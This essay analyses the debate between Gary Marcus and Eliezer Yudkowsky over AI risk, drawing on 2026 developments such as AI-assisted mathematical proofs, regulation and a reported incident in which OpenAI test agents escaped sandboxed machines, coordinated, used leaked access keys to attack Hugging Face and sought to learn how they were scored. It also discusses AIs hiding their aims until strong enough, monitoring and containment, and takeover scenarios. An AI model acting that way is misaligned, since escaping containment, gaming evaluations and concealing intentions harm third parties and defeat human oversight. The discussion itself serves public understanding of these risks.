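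At the end of 2025, Marcus thought the best system had completed at most four of the ten tasks, and perhaps none. The bet remains open. To win, Brundage needs at least two of the hardest four tasks, and the mathematical one looks the most promising after AI's results in 2026. Whether AI completes the discovery task may depend on how much human help the judges allow.

### The results of 2026

De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that in May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years, and that in September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. On October 6 the company published 722 articles of new mathematics. Its models worked on each result for an average of three hours, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).

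Then, on November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

Models were also improving at longer practical tasks. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR put this time horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and has found that it grows exponentially. A model that fails half the time is still unreliable by Marcus's standards, but people can discard the failures when they can check the answers.

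According to AI Forecast Ledger, Ars Technica reported in October 2026 on a study which found that AI coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human review had become the bottleneck. This fits Marcus's complaint about reliability, since people would have less to review if they could trust the code.

Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields. After OpenAI's October release, he said in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that the new system could be a step toward AGI or merely a clever use of Lean with no generality. Outsiders could not tell which, because OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), he called the Riemann result "truly, genuinely amazing"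 but argued that it did not mean AGI had arrived. Alpöge had guided the work for months, with help from Lean and a library of more than two million lines of formalized mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compared the result to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, a remarkable use of brute force that did not carry over to much else.

He described Lean as "a special-purpose symbolic AI solving system". He did not call its combination with Claude neurosymbolic in that essay, but pairing a neural network with a symbolic checker fits what he has long recommended. The proof supports his view that hybrids can do what an LLM alone may not do reliably. But it is hard to reconcile with a strong version of his claim about training data. Lean can reject a wrong step, but something has to propose the right ones, and nobody had proved the hypothesis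 before. Marcus could reply that Claude recombined familiar techniques under expert guidance, and he noted that he had heard of no new techniques in the proof.

The comparison with Deep Blue understates the change, since Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude also writes software and operates websites. Marcus also called the proof inelegant at 250,000 pages, repeating a figure that Alpöge admitted the next day was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at about 60,000 pages. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Lean version to 76,000 lines. De Toffoli and Duede object that such proofs give people no understanding. That matters a great deal to mathematicians, but an AI can be powerful or dangerous without helping people understand its proofs.

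Marcus may well be right that progress is faster where a computer can check the answer. That would offer limited comfort about superintelligence, because much of AI research is checkable too. A computer can test whether a program runs and whether a new training method improves a model's scores. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by mid-November a METR report had already led several forecasters to expect superintelligence sooner. He saw a substantial chance of it in 2027, though he warned against treating that as the expected course. Marcus had predicted a year earlier that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

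### What he wants governments to do

Marcus wants an international agency for AI, and he found an unexpected ally in Sam Altman. Just before they testified to the Senate in May 2023, Altman told him that he liked the idea. Marcus answered, "Tell the Senate," and Altman did. Altman also supported rules requiring developers to get approval before releasing more powerful systems, and Aaronson saw little difference between the two men that day. But OpenAI's lobbying soon seemed to Marcus not entirely consistent with Altman's testimony, and he worried that companies would capture their regulators.

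Marcus also favors a dedicated national regulator and a global treaty, which he expects to take about a decade to negotiate. At the roundtable he suggested that if developers could not control a version of GPT-4 that someone had deliberately made malicious, perhaps they should not build GPT-5 or GPT-6. Yudkowsky objected that a smart enough AI would pass such a test and could still wipe out humanity. Marcus agreed that passing would guarantee nothing, but thought that failing should worry everyone. His proposal would be far less disruptive than Yudkowsky's worldwide halt, but it would catch only the failures that people can already see and would miss an AI that had learned to hide its aims.

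In May 2026, Marcus and two co-authors published a commentary in Fortune, headlined with the complaint that the United States had 1,200 AI bills and no good way to test them. In October, after warning on television that AI would cost lives, he listed its present harms in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), including deepfake pornography, scams, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacks. He thought it was no longer hard to argue that generative AI had been "a net detriment to society", though he conceded that job losses had been smaller than some people expected and that friends of his had found it useful for coding.

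In November he turned to the companies' finances, and in *Game over, man?* (2026) he wrote that the AI bubble seemed to have finally popped. A crash could slow the training of new models, but it would not take existing models away from criminals or undo the access people have already given those models.

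## Where they part: hostile goals, second chances and human survival

At the 2023 roundtable, Marcus asked Yudkowsky why a machine more cunning than any person, if engineers had already built one, would certainly make wiping out humanity one of its goals. He said he had "never really understood that part". They then argued about what such a machine would try to do, whether people could learn from failed attempts to control it, and whether it could kill everyone.

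### Would a superintelligence act against people?

Marcus thinks Yudkowsky reads human motives into machines. He told the roundtable that AI systems had so far shown no real wants beyond what people program into them, and that he didn't see why a very smart machine should be malicious or deceitful. Even an evil genius did not worry him much, because he thought most super-geniuses "aren't actually that effective" and are busy with other things.

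Yudkowsky replied that an AI's indifference to humans is enough to cause extinction, because the AI would do whatever got it the most of what it wanted. He also denied that a machine could be brilliant and want nothing, since he expects that training a machine to succeed will give it goals.

This answers the point about malice, since an indifferent AI could be just as deadly if it had a use for what people need to live. But it does not fully answer Marcus's other complaint, that treating deadly goals as the default is "a presumption". To answer that, Yudkowsky needs the AI's goals to be very ambitious as well as wrong, because an AI whose goal is to finish one job and then stop has little use for the whole planet.

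Aaronson has called the orthogonality thesis a crucial underpinning of Yudkowsky's case. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. It is consistent with Marcus's remark that intelligence does not entail malice, but also with the claim that intelligence does not entail kindness. An AI's goals would then depend on how its makers trained it, and Marcus and Yudkowsky both think the present methods are poor.

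Marcus proposed hard-coding a ban on harming people. He and Yudkowsky agreed that nobody knew how to do this, and Marcus then said everything depended on whether smart machines would arrive before progress on that problem. Yudkowsky said he had tried to work on it 20 years in advance, and that AI's abilities were running "vastly ahead" of alignment. Marcus reasonably hoped that research might catch up if more people worked on it, but he had no evidence that it would. It had not caught up by September 2026, when Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Marcus quotes the post in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026).

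The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence about what capable AIs will do. OpenAI was testing thousands of agents on computers that were supposed to have no internet access. About 1,200 of them broke out and coordinated with one another, and roughly 700 took part in the attack, according to the explainer *The Hugging Face Incident*. METR, which investigated, concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test.

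Marcus and Yudkowsky reacted in opposite ways to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's popular account of these events. Yudkowsky and colleagues drew on it in their anniversary post, which describes secret AI "civilizations" whose members debated, anointed leaders and sacrificed themselves. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprinted an objection by Anil Seth, who writes on consciousness. Seth argued that agents do not want or feel anything, and that talking as if they did distracts people from OpenAI's lax security. A month later, in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), Marcus added that the so-called rogue agents "actually do what they are programmed to do".

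Seth may be right about feelings, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on them, since he says an AI "wants" things in the same sense that a chess program "wants" to win. Marcus's later remark is harder to defend, because nobody at OpenAI programmed the agents to attack Hugging Face. He had described the problem better at the roundtable, when he said that people program a system to do one thing and it does something similar but not quite the same. The break-in fits Yudkowsky's account of training better than Marcus's remark, but the agents were looking for information about a test, which is very different from having a lasting goal that would put them in conflict with humanity.

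### Would there be a second chance?

Marcus told Yudkowsky he was "not willing to let pass" the claim that alignment must work on the first try. Marcus expected the danger to unfold over time, with chances to correct mistakes before and after something went wrong. Researchers could use sandboxes, which are isolated computer systems where an AI can do no outside harm. They could also run simulations and study model organisms, which are AIs deliberately given a flaw.

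Marcus admitted he was improvising when he suggested that researchers might even learn from human sociopaths, who are often bright and do not share other people's values. Yudkowsky asked what strategy an honest person with an IQ of 70 could invent to defeat a sociopath with an IQ of 130. Marcus thought the comparison unfair because many people with IQs of 150 could work on the problem together.

Yudkowsky's main reply was that a smart enough AI would not reveal its intentions early. Hughes, the host, had suggested that an AI slightly smarter than people might first kill five of them, and that society would then step in. Yudkowsky said that by that logic nobody would steal on a large scale, because you could give people five dollars, see whether they stole it, and then trust the honest ones with a billion. Aaronson answered that anyone who steals a billion dollars has probably been dishonest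 before. Hughes added that small frauds lead people to build the systems that stop larger ones.

Yudkowsky's analogy is a good argument against trusting an AI just because it passed a test it could recognize. He made the same objection to Marcus's proposal to hold back new models until developers could control a deliberately malicious GPT-4. But the analogy does not show that every dangerous AI will be patient. Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might be smart in some ways and dumb in others, try to take over the world too soon, and fail. He would have welcomed such a warning if people responded by shutting everything down.

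Aaronson described a study in which researchers had looked inside a language model trained to lie and found traces of what it represented as true. Yudkowsky predicted that a good enough lie detector of this kind would one day reveal an AI planning to kill people, and asked, "Now what?" He thought developers would carry on for fear that China would get ahead. Marcus shared this worry. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky that scientists would get a warning they could learn from, but not much more confident that governments and companies would act on it.

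#### The break-in as a warning

Marcus could cite the Hugging Face attack as an example of a second chance. The agents misbehaved while they were far too weak to defeat humanity, people found out, and investigators could read the agents' reasoning afterward. Many of the security failures were also ordinary ones that engineers know how to fix. Marcus quoted the investor Jared Kubin, who wrote that OpenAI had let thousands of agents write to a shared folder, and that the agents had found 14 working Hugging Face access keys in public code.

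Yudkowsky could reply that the agents had worked in secret, and that the people in charge had ignored earlier warnings. *The New York Times* reported that months earlier, two employees had told OpenAI's executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to go as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. This is close to what Yudkowsky had predicted, except that the pressure came from a release schedule, not China.

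The agents' loyalties bear on an exchange at the roundtable, where Aaronson suggested that people might use a GPT-9 to stop a dangerous GPT-10 and Yudkowsky asked why GPT-9 would side with humans. In at least 20 transcripts from the 2026 incident, an agent questioned whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating. Three considered warning people, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in *Import AI 471* (2026) that the agents' communication and selflessness had made him much more worried that humans would lose a conflict with machines. All the agents were OpenAI's, though, so their behavior is weaker evidence of whether another company's AI, built and instructed to watch them, would have raised the alarm.

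Marcus blamed OpenAI and the government. He called the *Times* story "exactly the nightmare I have been warning about for the last three years", and wanted OpenAI's management replaced and its board held liable if it did nothing. Days earlier, in *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes* (2026), he had accused OpenAI of dragging its feet over disclosure while it notified dozens of outside organizations that its models might have affected them. The next day, in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026), he cited Axios for the number of incidents across the industry. Most had caused no known real-world harm. Yudkowsky and his co-authors had also complained about OpenAI's slow and partial disclosure, though Yudkowsky and Marcus disagreed about what the company's agents were.

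#### OpenAI's pause

The incidents did change what the industry's leaders said. Ronacher (2026) notes in *P(doom)* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that September for companies to pace the development of the most advanced AI, and that Altman and Musk agreed. Then a research model at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

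Marcus could say that a developer saw a warning, stopped and improved its safeguards, much as he had hoped in 2023. Yudkowsky could say that one company stopped for 11 days and then went back to building more powerful systems, whereas he had called for everyone to stop. The improvements were also mostly to containment. An agent with no internet connection cannot attack another company, but it might still do so if it were connected.

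Neither man gave a verdict on the pause in his comments from those weeks. Yudkowsky published his anniversary post four days before the pause began. During the pause, Marcus wrote about OpenAI's earlier failures and concluded that "we simply cannot trust OpenAI". Four days after it ended, he said in the television interview reported by Moriarty that self-regulation was not enough.

Yudkowsky was too pessimistic if he meant that no warning would make a developer stop, but he was right that the developer might not stop for long. The events of autumn 2026 cannot settle the technical dispute, because his first-try problem begins only when an AI is able to defeat humanity, and OpenAI's agents could not do that. People were able to try again after this failure, but that does not mean they could after a much worse one.

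### Would everyone die?

Marcus thinks it is very hard to kill a whole species. There are billions of people, some in places as remote as Antarctica, and they would not all respond to a pathogen in the same way. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he adds that humans are "remarkably resourceful". He expects people could eventually stop even a homemade biological weapon, perhaps after terrible losses.

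Yudkowsky had already argued in his opening statement at the roundtable that a superintelligence might build so many power plants that the Earth's surface became too hot for humans. Living in Antarctica would not help for long, and neither would resistance to disease. He also thinks the AI might aim to eliminate people so that they could not build a rival to it.

Marcus's argument works best for a single disaster, such as a plague or a nuclear war, after which the survivors can rebuild. He mainly fears disasters of this kind, so the argument explains well why he expects catastrophe and not extinction. It works less well for an opponent that stays, keeps growing stronger and can spend decades looking for survivors. If an AI had already defeated every government and could run its own mines and factories, humanity's large and scattered population would probably only delay extinction.

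But Yudkowsky still has to explain how a hostile AI would cause human extinction. Marcus pressed this point in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the CNN host Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus wrote that even with a hostile motive and superintelligence, someone must still show how the two lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species", and that he had never seen anyone do this with sophistication. He called the relevant part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt he had seen, but weak and unconvincing, and accused people who predict doom of knowing nothing about how wars work.

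The physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh makes a similar argument in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026). He complains that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on how everyone dies. Moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilization takes a long time, and he thinks nobody could prepare a synchronized global attack without being noticed. He rejects comparisons with chess, such as Soares's, because the physical world has delays and shortages that chess does not.

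Kaveh's main target is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI kills everyone by 2030, and his points about supply chains are strongest against such a short schedule. A patient AI could let people build the factories for it, since companies already want automated ones. Waiting would also give people more time to notice and resist, unless the AI seemed helpful throughout. So this dispute partly depends on the earlier one about whether a dangerous AI would reveal itself. The events of 2026 provide little evidence on the rest, because breaking into computers does not show that an AI could defeat armies or run an economy without people.

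### What their percentages mean

Marcus has given several answers on how likely extinction is. In March 2023 he posed a thought experiment that assumed a 1 percent chance, which was not his own estimate. Asked whether AI would kill everyone, he wrote in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, "I don’t know, and you don’t either." That June he told the news agency AFP that he was not personally very concerned about extinction, "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete enough (Hürriyet Daily News, *Human extinction threat ‘overblown’ says AI sage Marcus*).

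On May 15, 2025, Doom Debates released a two-hour debate between Marcus and Shapira, billed as being over whether p(doom) was about 50 percent or less than 1 percent. Marcus argued for the lower figure. He later recalled that at the time catastrophe had seemed likely to him but extinction "vanishingly unlikely".

Two months after the debate, Marcus raised his figure to "maybe 3%". He was alarmed by the thought of a rich, reckless person with worldwide influence, many robots and an AI beyond their control, and he named Elon Musk. He had not changed his mind about machines becoming malicious, and the AI in this scenario need not be very smart. At the launch of Grok 4, Musk had said that AI would probably be good for humanity, but that even if it was not, he would like to be alive to see it. Marcus also thought there was almost no chance that Musk would have a billion robots within the decade,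 and he ended the essay by warning of "significant harm to the world", which is much less severe than extinction.

In the title of his September 2026 post, Marcus denies that AI will kill all humans by 2030. That is consistent with his earlier 3 percent figure, which had no such deadline.

Yudkowsky's most quoted estimates are of the risk of extinction if somebody builds a superintelligence with present methods, while Marcus's 3 percent is the risk from AI overall, so the figures are not directly comparable. At the roundtable, Yudkowsky allowed for the chance that his whole model was mistaken, but his near-certainty about extinction still assumed that such a superintelligence had been built. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), which he co-wrote, likewise calls extinction "the expected outcome" if researchers build one this way. Yudkowsky and his co-authors would be moderately surprised if AI more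 capable than any human were still two decades away, so they also think this condition is likely to be met.

Suppose, for example, that extinction requires three steps: somebody builds a superintelligence, it escapes human control, and everyone then dies. The table gives invented probabilities for an imaginary pessimist and an imaginary optimist. Neither Yudkowsky nor Marcus has endorsed these figures. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have already happened.

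| Step | Pessimist | Optimist | Pessimist's figure divided by optimist's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds a superintelligence | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| It escapes control | 0.95 | 0.3 | about 3.2 |
| Everyone dies | 0.95 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| All three happen | about 0.81 | 0.015 | about 54 |

The pessimist's total is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81 percent, and the optimist's is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 1.5 percent. Most of the gap comes from the last two steps, which together make the pessimist's figure about 30 times higher. If the optimist accepted the pessimist's 0.9 for the first step, the optimist's total would rise only to 2.7 percent. Proof that superintelligence was coming soon would therefore narrow their disagreement only slightly.

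The example also shows how easily people can compare the wrong numbers. The pessimist puts the chance of extinction once a superintelligence exists at about 90 percent, 30 times the optimist's 3 percent. Comparing that 90 percent with the optimist's overall 1.5 percent makes the pessimist's figure look 60 times as high.

Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, argues that AI researchers are putting probabilities on things they have no framework for estimating. That is a good reason not to trust the exact figures, but splitting the estimate into steps is still useful because it makes people say which step they doubt. However, the three steps leave out extinction caused by an AI that is not superintelligent, such as the Musk scenario that is the reason for Marcus's 3 percent.
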